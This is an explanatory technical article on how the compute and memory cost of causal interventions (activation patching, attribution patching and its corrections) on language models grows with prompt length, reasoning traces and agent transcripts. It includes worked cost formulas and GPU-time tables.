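# How the cost of causal interventions on language models grows with prompt length and reasoning traces

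## Causal interventions, token positions and reasoning traces

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. One of its main tools for language models is the causal intervention, in which a researcher changes a value inside the model during a run and checks whether the output changes. The most common version, activation patching, replaces one internal value with the value it took on a different input. Much of the best-known work uses sentences of ten or twenty words. Models now write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and models that work as agents build up far longer records. Interventions take more computation on longer text, so length affects which behaviours researchers can study this way.

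### What there is to change

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model turns the token at each position into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still experiment on, the vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers.

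Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector, rather than overwriting it, through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the other half of each layer) work within a single position. Each neuron computes one number from the vector at that position and adds a fixed pattern back to the stream, in an amount that depends on that number.

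All of these components run once per token position. The model stores one set of parameters for the sixth head in layer 9, for example, but applies them at every position, so that head produces five outputs for a five-token prompt and five thousand for a five-thousand-token text. Every neuron and the residual stream at every layer also have separate values at each position. These values are the model's activations, and their number grows with the length of the text even though the model stays the same size.

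A forward pass is one complete run of the model from tokens to output. It produces logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A backward pass starts from one number computed from the output and works back through the model to compute gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would change that number. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

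In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. An activation at position 10 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 10, and changing it can affect only that position and later ones. Two prompts with the same opening also have the same activations throughout that opening, so a researcher comparing them has nothing to patch before the first token that differs.

### One patch, step by step

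Nanda uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" to explain what a patch can show. A model that has learned where both landmarks are continues the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris". A researcher might want to know whether one particular attention head carries the landmark's identity to the end of the prompt.

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations. This is the comparison prompt, the one that supplies the replacement.
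2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and note the logit difference, here the score for Paris minus the score for Rome.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head at the final token, "in", swap the head's output for the stored one, and let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Note the logit difference again. The change is the effect of the patch.

Suppose the logit difference is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the patched run gives +3, changing one activation at one position has moved the logit difference seven eighths of the way from Rome to Paris. Nanda regards such a flip as strong evidence that the head held the key information about which landmark the sentence names.

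Both prompts are in English, state where a landmark stands and call for a city, so the parts of the model that handle these shared features behave much the same in both runs, and patching barely changes them. Subtracting one city's score from the other's also cancels anything that raises both scores equally. Because of these controls, the experiment cannot show how the model comes to predict a city rather than some other kind of word.

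A patch that only destroyed the model's preference for Rome, without replacing it, would still move the difference from −4 to 0 and look half successful. Nanda suggests that Paris minus Berlin might be a more principled measure, because damaging the Rome answer does not by itself raise Paris above Berlin.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Moving an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce Paris, while moving one the other way tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry the landmark and either is enough, each passes the first test but fails the second, because the other head still supplies the landmark. If the model needs both heads, each fails the first test and passes the second. Backup heads, which do little until another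 head is damaged and then perform its function, can also make a patch on an important head appear to have no effect.

A single patch tests one place in the model. To find out where information travels, researchers run a sweep, a set of patches that tests every component of a chosen kind at every token position. Nanda describes a sweep of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct continuation is Mary. The sweep compares this prompt with a copy in which Mary gives the bag. In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of the giver's name have an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the final token, and patches at the positions in between have no effect. A test that treated the whole sentence as one block would have missed this shift. The sweep needs a separate forward pass for each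 combination of layer and position.

### Why looking is not enough

Some ways of studying a model's internals take less compute than causal interventions. A researcher can train a small classifier on the activations and check whether it can identify the landmark. If it can, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Attention patterns are easy to read because a head's attention weights show which earlier words it drew on, but they don't show whether the information it retrieved affected the output.

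In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that the attention a sentence received was only weakly related to its influence on later sentences. They studied written-out reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model and identified attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. To measure a sentence's influence, they replaced it and had the model write the rest again. They then ranked sentences by this influence and by the attention they received from those heads, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22. Random variation in the rewritten text probably lowers that figure somewhat. Even so, attention seems more useful for suggesting where to intervene than as a replacement for intervening.

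### Circuits, nodes, edges and features

The usual aim of patching is to find a circuit. Nanda admits that the notion is fuzzy and describes it as an arrangement of parameters that takes in some features and computes new ones. In practice researchers usually draw a circuit as a graph of the parts that matter for one behaviour. A node in the graph is a component at one position, such as the head at "in" in the example above. An edge is the direct influence of one node on another, leaving out anything that passes through a third. (Some published circuits merge all positions of a head into one node, which makes the graph smaller and hides the movement between slots.)

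Heads and neurons do not always make good units, because a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in activation space, found by an auxiliary model, that ideally each stand for one concept. One such model is the transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output with only a few of its many features active at a time. By replacing the MLP layers with transcoders, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which links the features active on one prompt to each other and to one output token. Features, too, are active or inactive separately at each position.

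### How long the texts are

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. The prompts in the examples above have fewer than twenty tokens, but prompts in ordinary use are far longer. For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. They found that the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens by late 2025, and that programming requests often exceeded 20,000.

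A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Its length depends heavily on the model and the task. *TRACE* (2026) lists averages from 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In two of the paper's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 and 3,903 tokens. The figures in *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) imply traces of about 2,400 tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 6,600 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though the two figures come from different models. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 4,208 tokens, or 144 sentences.

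A few thousand tokens is thus a fair middle value for open models on exam-style questions, but some traces are much longer. In *DoubtLess* (2026), 13% of runs on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, used up a budget of 32,768 thinking tokens. Companies often hide the traces of their newest models, so outsiders have to estimate trace length from price. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 each of the 30 problems from the 2026 contest once, and the most expensive answer cost about 19 times the median. The price includes hidden reasoning, so most of that spread probably comes from differences in trace length. Output limits are higher still, at roughly 64,000 to 384,000 tokens for the models tested in *SWE-Serve* (2026), several of which accept about a million tokens of context.

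An agent transcript records a task with many steps, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a command line, and the results. Tool results can make up much of the text, so a transcript can be very long even when the model writes little. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. At the median, a call to the model drew on about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and produced 214 new ones. Benchmark tasks are shorter, perhaps because each is a single job and a working session can contain many. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), agents working on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, accumulated an average of 68,700 to 80,100 tokens, depending on the configuration.

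Growth within a session is quick. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, examined 691,000 sessions of a Microsoft research agent from June 2026. The median context was 9,764 tokens at the first call, 41,045 at the eleventh and 68,118 at the thirtieth. (The later figures describe only the sessions that lasted that long, and the median session had 13 calls.)

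For a patching experiment, the transcript length that matters is the context length of the call that produced the behaviour. It is easily confused with two other quantities, the total number of tokens an agent consumes and the length of the full log. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied coding agents that resend the whole history to the model in every round, so the total counts the same early text repeatedly. A session that followed the Microsoft medians would have consumed well over a million tokens by its thirtieth call, although the context of that call would have held only 68,000. The full log can also be longer than any context the model received, because agents summarise or drop old material. Arya and colleagues found at least one such reduction in 91% of sessions with more than one call.

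If the prompt in the Colosseum test grew from twenty tokens to twenty thousand, there would be a thousand times as many token positions at which to test each head, and each test would mean running the model over a text a thousand times as long. Reasoning traces add a different difficulty, because the model wrote most of the text itself. Bogdan and colleagues argue that methods built around a single forward pass are too fine-grained for models that take in their own output. If the patched activation had already been changed when the model was writing, the model might have written different words after it. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to keep the original words or let the model write new ones.

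## How the cost of patching grows with the number of tokens

The compute needed for a sweep is the number of forward passes multiplied by the compute per pass. A longer prompt increases both, so the total grows at least with the square of the prompt's length. Sweeping a prompt ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much compute, and for very long texts the factor approaches a thousand. Some obvious shortcuts slow this growth, while others only reduce the total by a constant factor.

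### Counting the passes

Each patch needs its own forward pass, so testing n components at each of T token positions takes nT passes, plus one to store the activations of the comparison prompt and one for the unpatched baseline. The number n depends on the model and how finely the researcher divides it, but not on the prompt.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* lists the components usually patched, from the residual stream at a given layer down to single neurons and features. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, n is 48 for the residual stream, 1,200 for attention heads and 307,200 for neurons. On a prompt of 100 tokens, a sweep over heads takes 120,000 passes, and a sweep over neurons would take almost 31 million. Nanda uses the example of heads to argue for gradient-based estimates.

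Standard patching software, such as the *transformer_lens.patching* functions in the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, loops over every combination of layer, position and head that the researcher asks for and runs the model once for each. The same count applies to models that control robots. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two such models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* and say the method's drawback is that it needs a full extra pass for each layer and position.

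Researchers also repeat sweeps over many examples, since results from a single pair of prompts can be misleading. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, averaged effects over as many as 120 prompt pairs. This multiplies the compute required by the number of pairs, regardless of prompt length.

### What one pass costs

Most of the arithmetic in a pass over a short prompt comes from multiplying vectors by the model's parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters performs about 2PT operations on T tokens.

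Attention adds a part that grows faster. At every position, an attention head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of other positions to set the attention weights, and then uses those weights to mix the values. Both steps involve every pair of positions. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (2023) sets out the count term by term. In a layer whose heads have a combined width of d, the comparisons take 2dT² operations and the mixing takes another 2dT². Over L layers this comes to 4LdT², and the whole pass costs about

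**2PT + 4LdT²** operations.

*LEAP-LLM* (2026) uses the same formula, with a small extra term for turning the final vector into scores for the vocabulary.

No position can attend to later ones, so nearly half of the pairs don't need to be computed. Software that skips them halves the attention part to 2LdT². Tools that let a researcher read or edit attention weights often still compute the full grid of pairs, which has 400 million entries per head at 20,000 tokens.

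The parameter part and the attention part are equal when T = P/(2Ld), or P/(Ld) if the software skips the masked pairs. In a conventional design, each layer has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the MLP. P is then about 12Ld², so the crossover is at about 6d tokens, or 12d if masked pairs are skipped. Doubling the length doubles the compute for a pass well below the crossover and quadruples it far above.

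Wider models reach the crossover later. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, it would fall between 4,600 and 9,200 tokens, well beyond the model's limit of 1,024. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384, it falls between about 98,000 and 197,000. *InftyThink* (2025) describes the same pattern for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with attention dominating the total in small models but overtaking the rest in larger ones only when the text becomes extremely long.

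Multiplying the cost of a pass by the nT passes gives the cost of a sweep:

**2nPT² + 4nLdT³** operations.

The compute for a sweep therefore grows as T² on most prompts and approaches T³ on texts much longer than the crossover. The change is gradual, and at the crossover a 1% increase in length adds about 2.5% to the compute.

### An 8-billion-parameter model

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 32 passes per token (n = 32). This is one of the least compute-intensive sweeps. A prompt of 20 tokens takes 640 passes, while a prompt of 20,000 tokens takes 640,000, and each of those uses about 1,300 times as much compute as a pass over the short prompt. The longer text accounts for a factor of 1,000, and attention accounts for the rest.

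To convert operations into time, the table assumes 502 trillion operations a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, and software that skips the masked pairs. The speed comes from *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024), where 128 of these GPUs processed a million tokens with Llama 3 405B in 77 seconds. Few interpretability experiments run this efficiently, so most would probably take longer than the table shows.

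| Tokens | Forward passes | Time per pass | GPU time for the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 640 | 0.6 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 200 | 6,400 | 6 milliseconds | 41 seconds |
| 2,000 | 64,000 | 66 milliseconds | 70 minutes |
| 20,000 | 640,000 | 0.85 seconds | 150 hours |
| 119,000 | 3.8 million | 11 seconds | 1.35 years |

The last row uses the median history length in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. That length is about six times the one in the row above, but the sweep takes 79 times as much compute. Quadratic growth would have given a factor of 35. The increase is larger because attention makes up two thirds of the compute in every pass by 119,000 tokens.

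At this coarse level, patching short prompts takes almost no compute, and Kramár and colleagues say that patching large components on short contexts poses no performance problem. Even 150 hours on one GPU is less than a day on eight, which a well-funded group could devote to an important transcript. But averaging over 100 prompt pairs of that length would take 1.7 GPU-years, and patching each attention head separately would multiply that by the number of heads in a layer.

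### Neurons and pairs of positions

When the patched components are smaller, length becomes a problem at much shorter prompts. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (80 layers × 32,768 neurons per layer × 1,024 positions). At the speed assumed above, a pass over that prompt takes 0.29 seconds of GPU time, so patching every node once would take about 25 GPU-years.

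On a 20-token prompt, the same model has 52 million neuron nodes, and the sweep would take about three and a half GPU-days. On a 20,000-token prompt, it has 52 billion, and the sweep would take roughly 11,000 GPU-years. A laboratory with thousands of GPUs could in principle finish the 1,024-token sweep in days, but no plausible budget covers the 20,000-token sweep.

Compute grows even faster when a researcher tests which positions send information to which. An edge between two positions runs through an attention head, from a key or value at the earlier position to the head's output at the later one. A prompt of T tokens has about T²/2 such pairs for every head. TransformerLens includes a function that patches the attention weights one pair at a time. Testing every pair adds another factor of T, so compute grows as T³ at first and approaches T⁴ as prompts get longer.

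Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 heads in each layer. Testing every pair of positions in every head takes about 215,000 passes on a 20-token sentence, or a little over two minutes of GPU time. On a 20,000-token agent transcript, it takes 205 billion passes and about 5,500 GPU-years, which is infeasible.

### Savings that only change the constant

Batching, which means sending several runs through the GPU together, helps mostly with short prompts. The GPU reads all of the model's parameters from its memory on every pass. An H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read the 8-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, but only 0.6 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for 20 tokens. The 640 short passes would take about 3 seconds if run one at a time. Batching lets several runs share each read, which brings the total closer to the 0.4 seconds in the table.

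Batching helps less once a batch holds a few hundred tokens, because the arithmetic then takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory. A single run over 20,000 tokens already keeps the GPU busy, so batching such runs gains little. Researchers who time unbatched sweeps on short prompts will therefore see the time grow more slowly than T² at first, and may underestimate how long a sweep over a long prompt will take.

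A researcher can save more compute by not repeating work that the patch cannot affect. A patch doesn't change the values in earlier layers or at earlier positions, so the researcher can store those once and recompute only the later layers at the patched position and after it. Averaged over a full sweep, this means recomputing half the layers at half the positions, or a quarter of the parameter part.

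Attention benefits less because each recomputed position still attends to all the text before it, so on average two thirds of the query-key pairs remain. Recomputing only half the layers reduces this to a third of the original attention computation. In the 20,000-token example, the savings on attention and the rest of the computation together cut the sweep from 150 GPU-hours to about 41, a factor of 3.7. The saving is between threefold and fourfold at any length, so the scaling exponent stays the same.

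This reuse does not reduce accuracy. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains why for stored keys and values (the KV cache). They never depend on later tokens, so a continuation that starts from them gives the same output as a run from the beginning. This argument applies only to the opening of a text, so the researcher cannot reuse stored values from positions after the patch.

The interpretability library TransformerLens already supports part of this. Its *transformer_lens.past_key_value_caching* module provides a cache that researchers can freeze and share among many runs that begin with the same tokens. Skipping the lower layers also requires stored residual streams, which take up about 5 gigabytes for the example model at 20,000 tokens.

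A sweep needs fewer passes if it skips the opening that the two prompts share. In the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, the prompts first differ at the tenth of fourteen tokens, so only five positions remain and a residual-stream sweep of GPT-2 Small takes 60 passes instead of 168. But if the first difference always came about two thirds of the way through, a third of the positions would remain at every length, and the compute would still grow quadratically.

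### Savings that change the exponent

A sweep takes much less compute when the first difference stays close to the end as the text before it grows. Suppose two 20,000-token transcripts differ only within their last 20 tokens. The sweep of the 8-billion-parameter model needs 640 passes, the same as for a 20-token prompt, and each pass recomputes at most 20 positions. After one full pass to store the shared opening, the arithmetic for the whole sweep takes less than a second. Adding text at the front increases this time only linearly, because the same 20 positions attend to more keys.

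This saves an enormous amount of computation, and every patch is exact. But such a pair of prompts can only show how the model processes the difference in the final tokens, not which earlier passage it drew on, because the prompts share all of the earlier text. To study the effect of an instruction at the top of the transcript, the researcher has to put the difference near the beginning, which removes most of the saving.

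A cruder rule is to patch only the tokens that differ and skip the positions after them. The number of passes then no longer grows with T, so the total cost grows in proportion to T at first and to its square at longer lengths. In the John and Mary example, this rule would have missed the shift to the final token.

Researchers can also patch a component at all positions in a single pass. TransformerLens offers this for attention heads, and a sweep of GPT-2 XL's heads then takes 1,200 passes on a prompt of any length. The result shows which heads matter but not where in the text they matter. Nanda suggests starting this way and splitting only the important heads by position, which works unless a head has opposite effects at different positions that cancel out. (Treating each sentence as a unit is a compromise between one position and all of them.)

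Kramár and colleagues tested a more general version of the same idea, in which the search patches large random blocks of nodes together and splits the blocks with the biggest effects first. If only one of N nodes mattered, dividing each block into three would find it in about 3 log₃ N passes, or about 37 passes for the 640,000 nodes in the 20,000-token example. This logarithmic growth is the best case, because real behaviours involve many nodes. The method also assumes that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects, so the search can spend a long time in the wrong blocks when those effects cancel or depend on one another.

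In some experiments, the number of forward passes grows slowly with the number of tokens because of where the patches go. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on short arithmetic word problems, once with written reasoning and once with a direct answer. They then copied the output of each attention head at each reasoning token into the direct-answer run, always at the position after the words "The answer is". Each copy needed a separate forward pass.

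Testing all the heads for one reasoning token took 29.58 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU. At that rate, a 200-token trace takes about 1.6 hours and a 10,000-token trace about 82 hours. The time grows linearly because every patch goes into the same slot of the same short run, so a longer trace adds activations to test without lengthening the run. If Dura and colleagues had patched within the trace itself, each pass would also have taken longer as the trace grew.

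Much of that time is probably avoidable overhead. The model has 336 attention heads, so each pass took about 88 milliseconds. At 100 trillion operations a second, a fifth of the speed in the table above, the arithmetic for a 100-token prompt would take about 1 millisecond. Batching the passes should remove much of this overhead. The patched position is also the last one in the direct-answer prompt, so if the results for the earlier tokens were stored, each pass would recompute only one token. With both changes, a 10,000-token trace might take a few hours or less on the same hardware.

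The method with linear growth answers a narrower question. If patching in an activation shifts the direct answer, that activation contains something the model can use at the answer slot. But the model may not have used it that way in the original run, where the answer came after the full trace and could draw on all of it. Testing the original run requires patching inside the long text, which brings back both factors of T. Gradient-based estimates remove one of them by approximating the separate passes.

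## What gradient-based estimates save, and what still grows

Attribution patching replaces the separate forward passes of a sweep with a linear estimate, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of nodes in the model or positions in the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this cuts a sweep over a 20,000-token prompt from 150 GPU-hours to a few seconds. However, the estimates can be badly wrong, and researchers have tested them mostly on short prompts.

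### One backward pass for every node

A gradient describes only a tiny change in an activation. Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement value. Let a be a node's activation in the original run, a′ its activation in the comparison run, and m the number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit difference. The estimated effect of the patch is

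**(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a**

where the gradient comes from the original run. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose the head's output in the Colosseum example were only two numbers, and the Eiffel Tower prompt raised the first by 2 and lowered the second by 1. If the gradients were 2.5 and −1, the estimate would be 2 × 2.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 6. The real patch moved the logit difference by 7, so the estimate would be a little low.

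The researcher runs the model forward once on each of the two prompts and backward once on the original. The backward pass produces a gradient for every activation, so these three runs give estimates for every head, neuron and layer at every position. If the backward pass is counted as two forward passes, the total compute is about four forward passes. This compute grows in proportion to T at first and approaches T² growth on very long texts, which is one power of T less than a sweep.

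Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The speed-up grows with the number of tokens. For the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter model, it is 160,000 times at 20,000 tokens, and at 119,000 tokens gradient-based estimates reduce 1.35 GPU-years to about 45 seconds. For Chinchilla's neurons at 1,024 tokens, they reduce 25 GPU-years to just over one second.

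A head's score for a whole sentence is also the sum of its scores at the sentence's positions, so a researcher can regroup tokens without running the model again. Nanda points out that scores can be added this way only within a layer, because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

### Memory

The formula needs the activations and the gradients at the same time, and both take more memory as the text gets longer. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model has 14,336 neurons in each layer, as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B does. On 20,000 tokens, its neurons produce 9.2 billion activations, which take 18 GB at two bytes each. Holding the activations from both runs and the gradients takes 55 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, and the model's parameters use 16 GB of that.

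Researchers can reduce this memory use by keeping only the residual stream at each layer, about 5 GB per run, and recomputing each layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches it. This adds roughly one forward pass per prompt, so the total rises from four to six.

Attention weights are a bigger problem because their number grows with T². With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, the full grids hold 410 billion entries at 20,000 tokens and take about 800 GB per run. They outnumber the neurons beyond about 450 tokens. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention therefore never stores a full grid. It computes a small block of weights, uses it to mix the values and discards it, then computes the block again during the backward pass.

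Such software still returns the gradients for head outputs, queries, keys and values, so researchers can score these nodes on long texts at full speed. To score individual attention weights, they need modified code that computes the scores inside each block.

### Many output tokens

A backward pass starts from a single number, so explaining each token of a long answer separately takes one pass per token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes the same requirement for AttnLRP, a related method that also works backwards from the output.

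Explaining every token of a 20,000-token text separately would take 9.4 GPU-hours of backward passes in the running example. Skipping the positions after each explained token would reduce this to a little over four GPU-hours. The time again grows at a rate between T² and T³.

Exact patching avoids this problem because each patched forward pass gives new probabilities at every later position, so one sweep measures the effect of each node on all later tokens. The residual-stream sweep took about 41 GPU-hours when it reused stored values. For this task, the advantage of gradients therefore shrinks from a factor of 160,000 to about ten for the residual stream and about 300 for individual heads.

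A researcher can also add the log-probabilities of all the answer tokens and explain the sum with one backward pass. But a node that makes one token more likely and another less likely may then appear to have no effect.

### Edges

Gradients also speed up the search for edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares gradient-based methods with patching edges one by one, using GPT-2 Large and a John-and-Mary-type prompt. The patching search took about 18,000 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. The gradient-based methods scored all the edges in less than 10 seconds.

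*Beyond Patching* (2026) emphasises that the number of model runs does not depend on the number of edges. The arithmetic after those runs grows with the number of edges, because each edge has its own score, the product of the change in an earlier node's output and the gradient at a later node's input. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, forming these products already takes more compute than producing the vectors that go into them, even when each MLP layer counts as one node. For edges that stay at one position, this work grows in proportion to T.

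Patching the edges between positions exactly would take thousands of GPU-years. Estimating them with gradients adds little arithmetic, because the backward pass already computes a gradient for every attention weight. However, the scores for the 205 billion pairs in the 20,000-token transcript would fill about 410 GB, so a practical program would have to discard all but the largest as it ran.

### How the estimates miss important nodes

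In their 2024 paper on AtP*, a corrected version of attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues described two ways the original method's estimate can be close to zero for a node that matters.

One source of error in gradient-based estimates is saturated attention. An attention head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when one position has almost all the weight. Suppose two positions compete and the first leads by 7 points, which gives it a weight of 0.999. If a patch makes it trail by 7 points, its weight falls by 0.998, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.013 because the gradient at the starting point is so small.

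The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This is simple for queries because each query affects only the attention weights at its own position. The researcher combines the comparison run's queries with the original run's keys, which takes about as much compute as ordinary attention.

Keys are harder, because changing one key alters the weights at every later position. Recomputing all the weights for every key and query takes on the order of T³ operations. The paper avoids this by using the fact that when one score changes, the softmax keeps the other weights in the same proportions to each other. A single number therefore describes how all the weights for that query change, which reduces the total to the order of T² operations.

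Together, the corrections for queries and keys take less compute than two forward passes. The method uses both the attention weights and the scores before the softmax, and storing either in full would take about 800 GB in the 20,000-token example. Since the algorithm handles each query separately, software could probably process queries in blocks instead of storing the full arrays.

The other failure comes from effects that cancel. A node can raise the logit difference directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1. If an estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is only +0.1.

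GradDrop can recover effects that cancel out in a single backward pass. It repeats the pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The number of passes depends on the model's depth, not on the prompt, so a model with 32 layers needs 32 more backward passes, or about half that compute if the software reuses intermediate results.

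Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank nodes, then check the highest-ranked ones with exact patches. This catches nodes with inflated scores but misses important ones that rank too low. To put an upper bound on the effect of any node they missed, they also patch random groups of the remaining nodes.

The AtP* paper tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a country, a name or the choice between "a" and "an", and one prompt pair consisted of unrelated text fragments. Attribution patching found the important nodes with less compute than every alternative tested, and it was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated fragments. AtP* did noticeably worse when the patches tested whether a node was sufficient for the behaviour rather than necessary, which the paper could not satisfactorily explain.

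The longest prompt had only about 40 tokens. The paper works out how the computation needed for edge estimates changes with prompt length, but it doesn't test how their accuracy changes.

### Newer corrections

Later methods are mostly attempts to improve the gradient itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes integrated gradients, which average the gradient over m points on a straight line between the two inputs, so one unusually flat point matters less. This takes m forward and backward passes for all nodes together.

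Relevance patching keeps the single backward pass but treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which the model rescales each vector before a layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared it with exact patches on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

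That improvement may not carry over to long texts. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that holding attention weights constant can discard crucial information. A method that does so cannot detect a node whose role is to direct attention to the right passage, and finding that passage is a large part of answering from a long transcript.

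The table lists the compute for each method in the 8-billion-parameter model, assuming the same speed as earlier and no extra passes to save memory.

| Method | Compute, in forward passes | GPU time at 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sweep of the residual stream | 640,000 | 150 hours |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 3.4 seconds |
| Attribution patching with the query-key correction | up to 6 | 5 seconds |
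| Attribution patching with both repairs | about 70 | 1 minute |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | about 31 | 26 seconds |
| Relevance patching | 4 | 3.4 seconds |

Some corrections to attribution patching bring back the computation it saved. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the patched component itself. The largest term missing from the estimate is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Computing this term takes one more backward pass for each head.

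The correction helped much more on some tasks than on others. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain attribution patching had an error of about 20% on the John-and-Mary task and 53% on factual recall. These errors are averages over the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. A five-step version of the correction reduced the error to 3.5% on the John-and-Mary task but only to 49% on factual recall. The single-step version took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Integrated gradients, computed separately for each head, would have taken about 25 GPU-days. Splitting the heads by position would multiply these times by the number of tokens.

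Measuring some of the errors and inferring the rest takes less compute than measuring them all. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that errors on one prompt tend to share a sign. They patched a sample of neurons exactly, then shifted the estimates for all the other neurons by the sample's median error. With 256 exact patches per layer, the average error in Google's Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than when the same compute was used to check only the largest estimates.

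For the running example, 256 patches in each of 32 layers would take about two GPU-hours at 20,000 tokens. It is unclear whether 256 patches per layer would still be enough, because each layer would have neurons at 20,000 positions to represent. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, but on standard short tasks.

### Accuracy on long prompts

A brief literature search found no study of how the error in these estimates changes with prompt length. The nearest result is for a method that reads attention weights rather than estimating the effect of a patch. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that an attention head's weights remained a robust guide to the source of an answer in longer contexts, for models built to handle them.

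In a 20,000-token text, the last token's attention weights average 1/20,000, and the gradient for an attention score shrinks along with its weight. If a patch would make a head attend to a passage it had ignored, plain attribution patching will probably give that patch a score near zero. The query-key correction should help here.

Activations near the start of a long text can also affect the answer through many later positions. If most of the error arises downstream, as Zhang and Wang found, these extra routes could add to it, although errors along different routes might cancel. Their experiments changed a single token or swapped names in short prompts, so they don't show which happens in long texts.

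Repetition causes a different problem. Edin and colleagues describe a head that splits its attention equally between two positions with the same information. Lowering either position's attention score changes almost nothing, because the softmax moves the weight to the other. They found such cases in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. An agent transcript that repeats a file name or an instruction many times may contain far more.

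Here the gradient approximates a single patch fairly well, since an exact patch would also show almost no effect. Both methods miss what happens when all the copies change together. Edin and colleagues therefore flatten the softmax during the backward pass to estimate that joint effect. This aim helps explain why Zhang and Wang found the flattened-softmax method worse than plain attribution patching at predicting single patches in 12 of 13 comparisons.

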